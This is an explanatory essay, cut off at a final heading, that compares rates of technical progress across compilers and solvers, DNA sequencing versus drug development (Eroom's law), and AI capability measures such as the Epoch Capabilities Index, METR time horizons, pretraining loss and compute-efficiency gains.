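The fastest of these three records comes from nanoGPT, a public race to train a small language model on fixed hardware until it predicts unseen text to a set standard. METR cites an estimate that training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the starting model, which means it has halved every nine months. But in 2024 the contestants were mostly catching up with methods already in use elsewhere, and they can tailor everything to one small model and one target. Their progress doesn't measure how much more efficient the training of large language models has become.

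### No single rate

The table puts these results on a common scale. "Double" here means doing the same task in half the time or half the steps.

| Software | Period | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM compiler | 2010–2020 | 40–75 |
| Compilers, whole-number programs | 1955–2000 | 26 |
| Compilers, scientific programs | 1955–2000 | 15 |
| Median algorithm family, input of 1 thousand | since 1940 | 12 |
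| Median algorithm family, input of 1 billion | since 1940 | 2.8 |
| Gurobi | 2021–2025 | 8 |
| Linear programming solvers | 2001–2020 | 6.3 |
| Mixed-integer programming solvers | 2001–2020 | 3.5 |
| Stockfish, at equal quality of play | 2021–2024 | 1.2 |
| nanoGPT | 2019–2026 | 0.7 |

Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in many of the areas studied. That range is reasonable for SAT solvers, planning software and some physics simulations, but far too high for compilers and for the nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families that have barely improved. Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that improve unusually fast or slowly, and that mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because of its progress.

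The doubling times in the table range from nine months to several decades, and the spread among Sherry and Thompson's families is even wider. The fastest 14% each doubled in under four months on average, while some textbook problems are still solved with the same basic method as at the start. An average across all software would therefore be a poor guide to any particular program.

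## Why did DNA sequencing get cheap while drugs got dearer?

For a few years the cost of reading a person's DNA fell faster than the cost of computing ever has, but the research cost of a new drug rose for six decades. The contrast is harder to explain because drug companies use DNA sequencing and hoped it would lead them to better drugs.

### How machines read DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and sequencing means finding their order. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read each one, and use a computer to work out how they fit together.

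For about thirty years, laboratories mostly sequenced DNA with a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. An enzyme copies a fragment repeatedly in a mixture that contains a few altered bases, and each copy stops growing when the enzyme adds one of them. This leaves copies of every possible length, each ending in an altered base with a coloured label. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube. The colour of the shortest copy gives the first base, the next shortest gives the second, and so on. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, and the standard machines of the early 2000s had 96 tubes.

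Later sequencing machines read millions of DNA fragments at once, and current ones read billions. The most common type fixes the fragments to a glass surface and adds a glowing base to each. A camera photographs the surface, the colours show which base each fragment received, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle uses one dose of chemicals to read a base from every fragment, so the cost per base falls whenever engineers fit more fragments onto the surface.

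The early versions could read only 75 to 150 bases from each fragment, compared with 500 to 600 for Sanger's method. Short pieces are harder to fit together, so laboratories had to read each part of the genome about 30 times on average instead of 6. They switched to the new machines anyway because each base cost so little to read.

### How fast the cost fell

The first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion to sequence, by NHGRI's estimate. By the time it was finished in 2003, a second one would have cost about $50 million. NHGRI has published sequencing costs from 2001 to 2022 for the centres it funds, and most charts of sequencing costs use these figures.

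The series includes labour, chemicals, overheads, the first stage of data processing, and machines, whose price it spreads over three years. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the series leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, and later analysis such as assembling the fragments and finding where a person's DNA differs from other people's. It therefore tracks the cost of raw data, which is lower than the cost of a result that a doctor can use.

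Sequencing a genome cost about $8.9 million in July 2007 and about $10,500 in July 2011, an 848-fold drop. The number of genomes sequenced per dollar therefore grew at a continuous rate of 169% a year (ln 848 / 4), and the cost halved about every five months (0.693 / 1.69 = 0.41 years). The cost fell much more slowly before and after this period.

| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
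| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95 million to $8.9 million | 20 months |
| July 2007 to July 2011 | $8.9 million to $10,500 | 5 months |
| July 2011 to May 2022 | $10,500 to about $500 | 30 months |

Part of the steep fall in sequencing cost comes from how NHGRI kept its records. Its figures describe Sanger machines up to October 2007 and the new machines from January 2008, and the cost fell by more than half between those two dates. Engineers had been improving the new machines for several years by then, but the figures didn't include that progress until the sequencing centres switched.

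The cost fell more per base than per genome, because laboratories had to read five times as many bases per genome after the switch. The cost per base fell about 4,200-fold between 2007 and 2011, halving every four months. But the job had also become easier. From 2008 the figures are based on the assumption that a laboratory can match its fragments to an existing human genome, and a species with no existing genome to match against would need more reading.

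After 2011 the cost fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict, and most of the progress came in bursts. It dropped from just above $4,000 to under $1,500 in the second half of 2015, then took more than six years to fall to a third of that. Weak competition may be one reason. One company, Illumina, dominated the market for most of the 2010s, and the prices laboratories pay for machines and chemicals include the supplier's profit. If so, the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that sequencing had become harder to improve.

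### What a genome costs in 2026

Several companies now compete with Illumina and advertise prices well below NHGRI's last figure. According to SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*, Illumina's list price in early 2026 was $200 per genome, compared with $100 on a machine that Element Biosciences was about to launch and $80 on one from Ultima Genomics. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a price of $60 per genome.

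These prices aren't comparable with NHGRI's. The "$1,000 genome" that Illumina promised in 2014 covered only the chemicals, according to *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*, from Complete Genomics, a rival manufacturer. Laboratories also pay for staff, sample preparation, data storage and the machine. Element's machine costs $689,000. The lowest prices also depend on keeping a machine busy, and Ultima's largest can sequence 60,000 genomes a year, according to Front Line Genomics.

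The price of sequencing fell from $1,000 in 2014 to $60 in 2026, halving about every three years. Comparing the $60 with NHGRI's $500 for 2022 would make the fall look twice as fast, mostly because the two figures include different costs.

The quality of sequenced genomes also varies. Illumina (2025) complains that Ultima measures its accuracy on a selection that leaves out 4.2% of the genome. Illumina has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint shows how two companies can sell slightly different products as a "genome". By contrast, researchers in 2026 published the first complete genome of a living person, with the chromosomes from each parent assembled separately. This now costs about $5,000, according to the Taiwanese news report *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

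The report compares that with about $5 billion in today's money for the Human Genome Project, a nearly million-fold fall. But the project also paid for mapping, new technology and work on other species. A second genome would have cost $50 million in 2003, and the fall from that figure is only 10,000-fold.

The best-supported estimate for 2026 is that a large laboratory spends about $100 on materials to sequence an ordinary genome, give or take a factor of two. Customers pay more for a finished service. Human Longevity (2026), for example, sells clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599.

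### Writing DNA is a slower business

The price of DNA synthesis, which means making DNA to order, has fallen far less than the price of sequencing. A made-to-order gene cost very roughly $10 per base in 2000 and a little under 10 cents by 2020, a hundredfold fall, or a halving every three years. The cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 100,000-fold in about the same time.

The chemistry helps explain the difference. Most manufacturers still build DNA one base at a time with a method from the early 1980s, and each addition fails in a small share of the strands. If 99.5% of additions succeed, only 37% of strands are complete after 200 bases. Companies therefore make genes by joining short pieces and checking the result. Synthesis errors end up in the product, whereas a sequencing laboratory can deal with errors by reading the same stretch again and taking the majority answer, which adds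 little cost because the machine already reads billions of fragments.

### How genomics borrowed Moore's law

Genomics researchers soon pointed out that their field had progressed faster than the computer industry. "We have put Moore's law to shame," Alan Guttmacher, then NHGRI's acting director, told a meeting of health educators in 2009. NHGRI's web page on sequencing costs has a chart comparing them with Moore's law. In *More than Moore's Mores*, the historian November (2018) describes the chart as a way to persuade taxpayers to see genomics, like computers, as a technology that would soon change their lives.

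November points out that the comparison is a little odd, because faster computers were one reason sequencing improved. More seriously, it presents a cheaper tool as if it were medical progress. Another historian, Michael Fortun, argued in 1999 that the Human Genome Project lacked a clear goal apart from distant medical benefits, so speed became a goal in itself. Chips had put computers into offices and homes within 15 years of Moore's 1965 article, but November writes that genomics had produced little that ordinary patients would notice over a similar period. In a small study at Stanford in 2014, doctors who tried whole-genome sequencing found so many unexplained variations in each patient that the results were hard to use.

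November doesn't think the public was simply fooled. NHGRI said openly in 2011 that most improvements in healthcare would come after 2020, and a chart of falling costs gave people a reason to keep paying for research that would take decades. Medicine has since found uses for sequencing, especially in diagnosing children with rare diseases. Doctors may still fail to find a genetic cause in more than half of these cases, according to Adam Phillippy, a senior author of the complete genome published in 2026.

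### Eroom's law

Drug development should have benefited from cheaper gene sequencing, but its record is much worse than sequencing's. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, reported that US drug approvals per inflation-adjusted research dollar halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall they named "Eroom's law".

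Only drugs with a new active ingredient count, and each counts once, whether it saves millions of lives or is only slightly better than an existing drug. An approval from the 1960s also counts the same as one today, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now asks for much more evidence. Scannell explains that the number of approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year for decades, so the fall in approvals per dollar comes almost entirely from rising spending.

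Meanwhile the tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s, and working out a protein's structure by X-ray took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier.

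The 2012 paper proposed four causes, the first of which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would sell badly if every old Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them, and new drugs face similar competition from old ones whose patents have expired. Generics, the cheap copies of those old drugs, made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Scannell considers this arguably the most important cause, partly because the competition pushes companies out of areas where research used to succeed, such as antibiotics, and towards diseases where research has mostly failed, such as Alzheimer's.

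The second cause is that regulators have become more cautious. Each drug disaster leads to stricter safety rules, which regulators rarely relax, so trials get larger and slower. The third is companies' tendency to add staff and projects without much evidence that they will help. In the early 1960s companies could afford this because the industry's profits were about twice its research spending. Research spending is now higher than profits.

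The fourth cause is how companies looked for drugs. From the 1980s they increasingly began with a single protein thought to cause a disease, then tested huge numbers of molecules to find one that acted on it. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues thought the industry had overestimated how often such a molecule would help a patient, given how little anyone understood about most diseases.

Stricter rules and wasteful spending could make drugs more expensive to develop even if good ones were as easy to find as in 1950. Competition from old drugs makes discovery harder, but only by moving research towards harder diseases. The 2012 paper didn't measure how much each cause contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects since.

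Scannell and Bosley object that the common explanation, that the industry has picked the low-hanging fruit, is often circular. People judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how much research they take, then use that difficulty to explain why they take so much research. The explanation also tends to underestimate how difficult the early discoveries were. To be useful, it has to identify what has run out, and Scannell and Bosley think it may be good laboratory tests.

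### Why a faster test may not help

A company can't try thousands of molecules on patients, so it tests them on substitutes such as cells in a dish, mice or computer models. Scannell and Bosley call the quality of a substitute its predictive validity. They define it as the correlation between how well candidates do in the test and how well they would do in a later, more definitive one, ultimately in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless.

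They then modeled drug development statistically as a series of tests. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good enough to succeed, and a company runs four tests in a row, each with a pass mark that only a tenth of the original candidates would reach. If each test has a correlation of 0.9 with the final result and with the other tests, the company screens 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9% of those that pass all four tests are failures. If the correlations are 0.3, it screens about 739 candidates for each good one, and 52% of those that pass are failures. The company with poor tests would have to screen about 34 times as many candidates to find the same number of good drugs, and a much larger share of the candidates it sent into human trials would still be failures.

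Changes much smaller than a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 also matter. When good candidates are rare, changing the correlation by 0.1 often affects the share of successes more than testing ten times as many molecules. Researchers can easily measure a tenfold increase in a machine's speed and show it to a manager, but few would notice a change of 0.1 in the correlation.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average test has become worse because good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure, for example, predicted human results well, and the drugs companies found with them are now cheap generics. Companies would earn little by looking for more. The diseases that still need drugs are largely those with poor tests, which companies keep using because they have nothing better.

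This would explain how drug research could get worse while each of its tools got better. It also fits the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers tried few drugs but often tried them on patients at an early stage, in ways now considered unethical. However, the claim that predictive validity fell is hard to check, because nobody can put a large number of molecules through every test and then give them all to people. Scannell and Bosley therefore have no direct measurements of a fall, though their model shows that a modest one would be enough to explain the decline in drug research.

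Better tests are also hard to fund. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a trial shows that a new way of treating a disease works, competitors can use the idea without paying for the test that led to it. Scannell argues that companies therefore spend too much on new chemistry and too little on finding out whether it will help patients.

### Has the decline stopped?

By the original measure, the steady decline ended around 2010. FDA approvals have roughly doubled since then, to 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). If the old trend had continued, a research dollar would have produced only about a third as many approvals in 2025 as in 2010.

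The recovery is small compared with the earlier fall. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of research and development at more than $3.5 billion per new drug. It examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, and found that efficiency had stabilised but the industry still faced serious problems.

The new drugs also tend to have fewer potential patients. About half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Many of these diseases come from a fault in a single gene, so researchers can identify the right patients and build a laboratory test that resembles the illness. Cheap sequencing has helped with these diseases, as Scannell and Bosley's theory would predict, but much less with common diseases, in which many genes each have a small effect.

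Financial returns have recovered more strongly. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the expected annual return on large companies' research at 4.3% in 2023 and 7.0% in 2025. But the figure depends on sales forecasts, and much of the rise comes from a few highly successful drugs for obesity and diabetes. A single popular drug can raise the industry's return even if new drugs are no easier to find.

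Meanwhile, the number of drugs companies had in development roughly quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell 3.9% by the start of 2026. This was the first fall since the mid-1990s, though Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* notes that a change in data collection accounts for part of it.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI could improve on this record, but the early trial results are mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, about 40% had succeeded. This is close to the usual rate, although only ten molecules had got that far.

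If the pattern holds, AI has so far been better at designing molecules with good drug properties than at choosing which biological mechanism to target. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with the help of computer simulation and machine learning, succeeded in two large phase 3 trials in 2025. An approved drug already targeted the same protein, so zasocitinib's designers knew the mechanism worked.

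Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more ambitious case because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein as well as to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works.

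Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because the data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train it well. That forecast predates the strongest current models. Clinical trials can't yet test it properly, because the drugs that had reached phase 2 by 2025 were designed with software that was already several years old. Most of the main trial results for molecules designed with 2026 models will come in the 2030s.

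### The tool and the outcome

A tool can improve a thousandfold and barely change the cost of the final product if most of the spending is elsewhere. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on finding candidate drugs and 90% on testing them in people, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Making the first stage free would cut the cost of each approved drug by 10%, while raising the success rate to two in ten would halve it. Cheap sequencing mostly affects the first stage, so it makes a large difference only when it also helps companies choose better candidates, as it has for some genetic diseases.

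Biomedicine can therefore appear to be advancing or slowing over the same years, depending on the measure. Between 2007 and 2011 the cost of sequencing a genome halved every five months, while the long-run trend was for the research cost of each drug to double every nine years. Both figures are correct, but sequencing is a tool for biomedical research, and the cost of developing drugs is a closer measure of progress towards what that research is meant to produce.

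Patients care about living longer and feeling better, which the number of new drugs per dollar doesn't measure either. Scannell notes that nobody can measure precisely how many healthy years a new drug adds. Old drugs keep working after their patents expire, when their price often drops to about a tenth of the branded price. Patients can therefore get more effective treatments for less money than in the past, even though each new drug costs far more to develop.

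## How fast is machine intelligence improving, and what drives it?

Drug researchers can at least count approved drugs. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for intelligence, so AI researchers track progress indirectly, through test scores, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, and how well they predict text. By all of these measures, AI has recently improved faster than before, but the timing and size of the speedup vary by measure.

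### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Most are informative for only a year or two, because almost all models fail them at first and almost all pass them soon after. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining many benchmarks into one long record of AI progress. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

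The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

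The scale has no natural zero, so a model with a score of 150 isn't twice as capable as one with 75. Progress on the index is therefore measured in points per year and has no doubling time. A single score also doesn't show how models differ in their strengths. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of coding problems and worse on one involving images.

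The best available models have improved at a fairly steady rate, with one acceleration. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units per year, or 1.95 times as fast. On its own, this was weak evidence, because the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Later results support the finding. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. One of the four measures Epoch checked, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent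 training on such conditions.

The acceleration seems to have come at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the blogger nostalgebraist, attributes that year's acceleration to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Some people credit this later speed-up to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working later. METR's chart of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, has a recent trend of 29 points a year, but dprkay (2026), who redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought a one-off jump followed by a smaller change in slope would fit about as well.

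Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that Epoch AI's industry-wide trend is 16.6 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, and then reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on software tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

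Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long, not that it works for that long itself. Many jobs need a higher success rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

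METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, a continuously compounded growth rate of 119% a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to go on. With more models, the doubling time since then was about three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's update. That is a continuously compounded growth rate of 238%, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

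The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR had timed unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would also change.

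Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

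At the faster rate, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes would grow in a year to about 50 hours, more than a working week. Timing people on tasks that long is slow and expensive. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average loss over a large amount of unseen text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It never reaches zero, because text is not perfectly predictable.

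Unlike a benchmark, loss doesn't run out of hard questions. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and proposed that AI companies use loss to help set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured each model on the same unseen text from its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI calculated loss per token using natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models.

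In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since given a range of four to ten times for this speedup, depending on how the trend is fitted.

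The slow early line averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released within a few months of each other. It then barely changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

The plateau suggests a less dramatic explanation for the bend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used its existing computing power to scale up several times in quick succession. Part of the steep fall would then be delayed progress, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught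 up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's loss then fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up was less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's continued decline before 2026 fits gw's view that the plateau was OpenAI's own problem, but trouble at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up too. The two companies used different text, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable.

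Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that recent models have had more training on code. Ivanov found that this made little difference for 19 models that anyone can download, because their losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the loss even if a model predicts equally well.

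### When the measures disagree

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. At 16.6 points a year, the gap equals about 16 months of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect because developers apply it after pretraining.

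The table shows how much each trend has changed.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI method, original units | 0.35 a year, before April 2024 | 0.69 a year, from April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Time horizon | doubling every 7 months, first estimate | doubling every 3.5 months, recent models | 2 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falling 0.022 a year, before February 2026 | falling 0.156 a year, from February 2026 | 7.1 |

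OpenAI's loss was flat during the acceleration of 2024, and METR finds no bend in the ECI matching the 2026 bend in loss. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks with the same loss. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress has sometimes come more from lower loss and sometimes more from better use of additional output.

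Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in AI isn't reflected in loss. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a range of 35–75%) wasn't reflected in loss. The share may differ at OpenAI or Anthropic.

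The ECI and the time horizon agree much better with each other. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score fairly accurately (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the two measures aren't fully independent, since both depend on tasks that researchers can score automatically, and developers train their models on tasks of that kind. It is a separate question whether any of these scales can be compared with transistor counts or genome costs.

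### Growth in training compute

Developers can make a model better by using more compute to train it, or by using the same compute more effectively. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. This is a continuously compounded growth rate of 141% a year, or a doubling about every six months.

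Better chips explain only a minority of that 141% annual growth. The performance of AI chips per dollar grew about 40% a year between 2023 and 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but dividing 2.41 by 1.4 leaves growth of roughly 70% a year that must have come from other changes, mainly buying more chips and running them for longer.

### Compute efficiency gains

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The factor by which they reduce the compute is called the compute efficiency gain. If an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a new one needs a quarter as many, the gain is 4. A developer who uses the new method with 10²⁴ operations gets a model as good as the old method would produce with 4 × 10²⁴. Researchers call this larger figure, the gain multiplied by the actual compute, "effective compute".

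One way to estimate the gain in training efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute in each period, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. Few models reach exactly the same level, so an estimate may depend on a single pair, which can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

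The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, models made by Meta, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the best ones. Keeping capability constant while b rises means that ln(F) can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year. Training compute can therefore fall by a factor of e^1.77, about 6.

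The answer depends heavily on k. Using only the second Llama generation gives a 4-fold gain per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. A smaller k means compute raises capability less, so better methods account for more of the progress in the formula.

Ho surveyed the published estimates in a post for Epoch AI. Most central estimates for pretraining fall between 3 and 20 times a year, with error bars from 1.1 to 300. A simpler method, comparing two models, implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

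Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold yearly improvement means doubling every three and a half months, and the range is equivalent to doubling times of two months to a year.

Other researchers have found serious problems with the statistics. An earlier paper by Ho assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result, because companies with the most compute often have the best methods too, and a formula that uses only compute and dates can't separate the two effects. Ho accepts that growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

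Compute is also hard to count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the large model's, which makes the efficiency gain look enormous. Developers can also tune models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to measure capability, which inflates the estimated gain further.

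### Gains that grow with scale

If training efficiency grew 10 times a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models have much in common.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models while switching off recent improvements one at a time, including better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and better ways of representing the order of words. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Their effects also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

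This was far below an earlier estimate by Ho and others that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute could account for much of the difference.

The larger advance was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back directly at every earlier word. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the paper found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version gives 7.9 and 29. In both versions, the gain roughly quadrupled when compute rose 30-fold.

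The other change was in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A rule from 2020 put too much into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The older rule wasted little compute on small models but more on large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues projected these trends up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Reaching 22,000 would require a further factor of 6.5.

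If they are right, spending on compute may account for much of what researchers had credited to a flow of new ideas. Suppose a company keeps the same Transformer design and only adds more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against last year's Transformer. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison.

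The ideas still matter. Someone had to invent the Transformer before extra compute could improve its results, and an LSTM given the same compute would have done far worse. As with SAT solvers and faster computers, there is no obvious way to separate how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute.

The projection to 2023 also extends about five powers of ten beyond the data, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. A small error in the slope would therefore become a large error in the result. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

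### Better data

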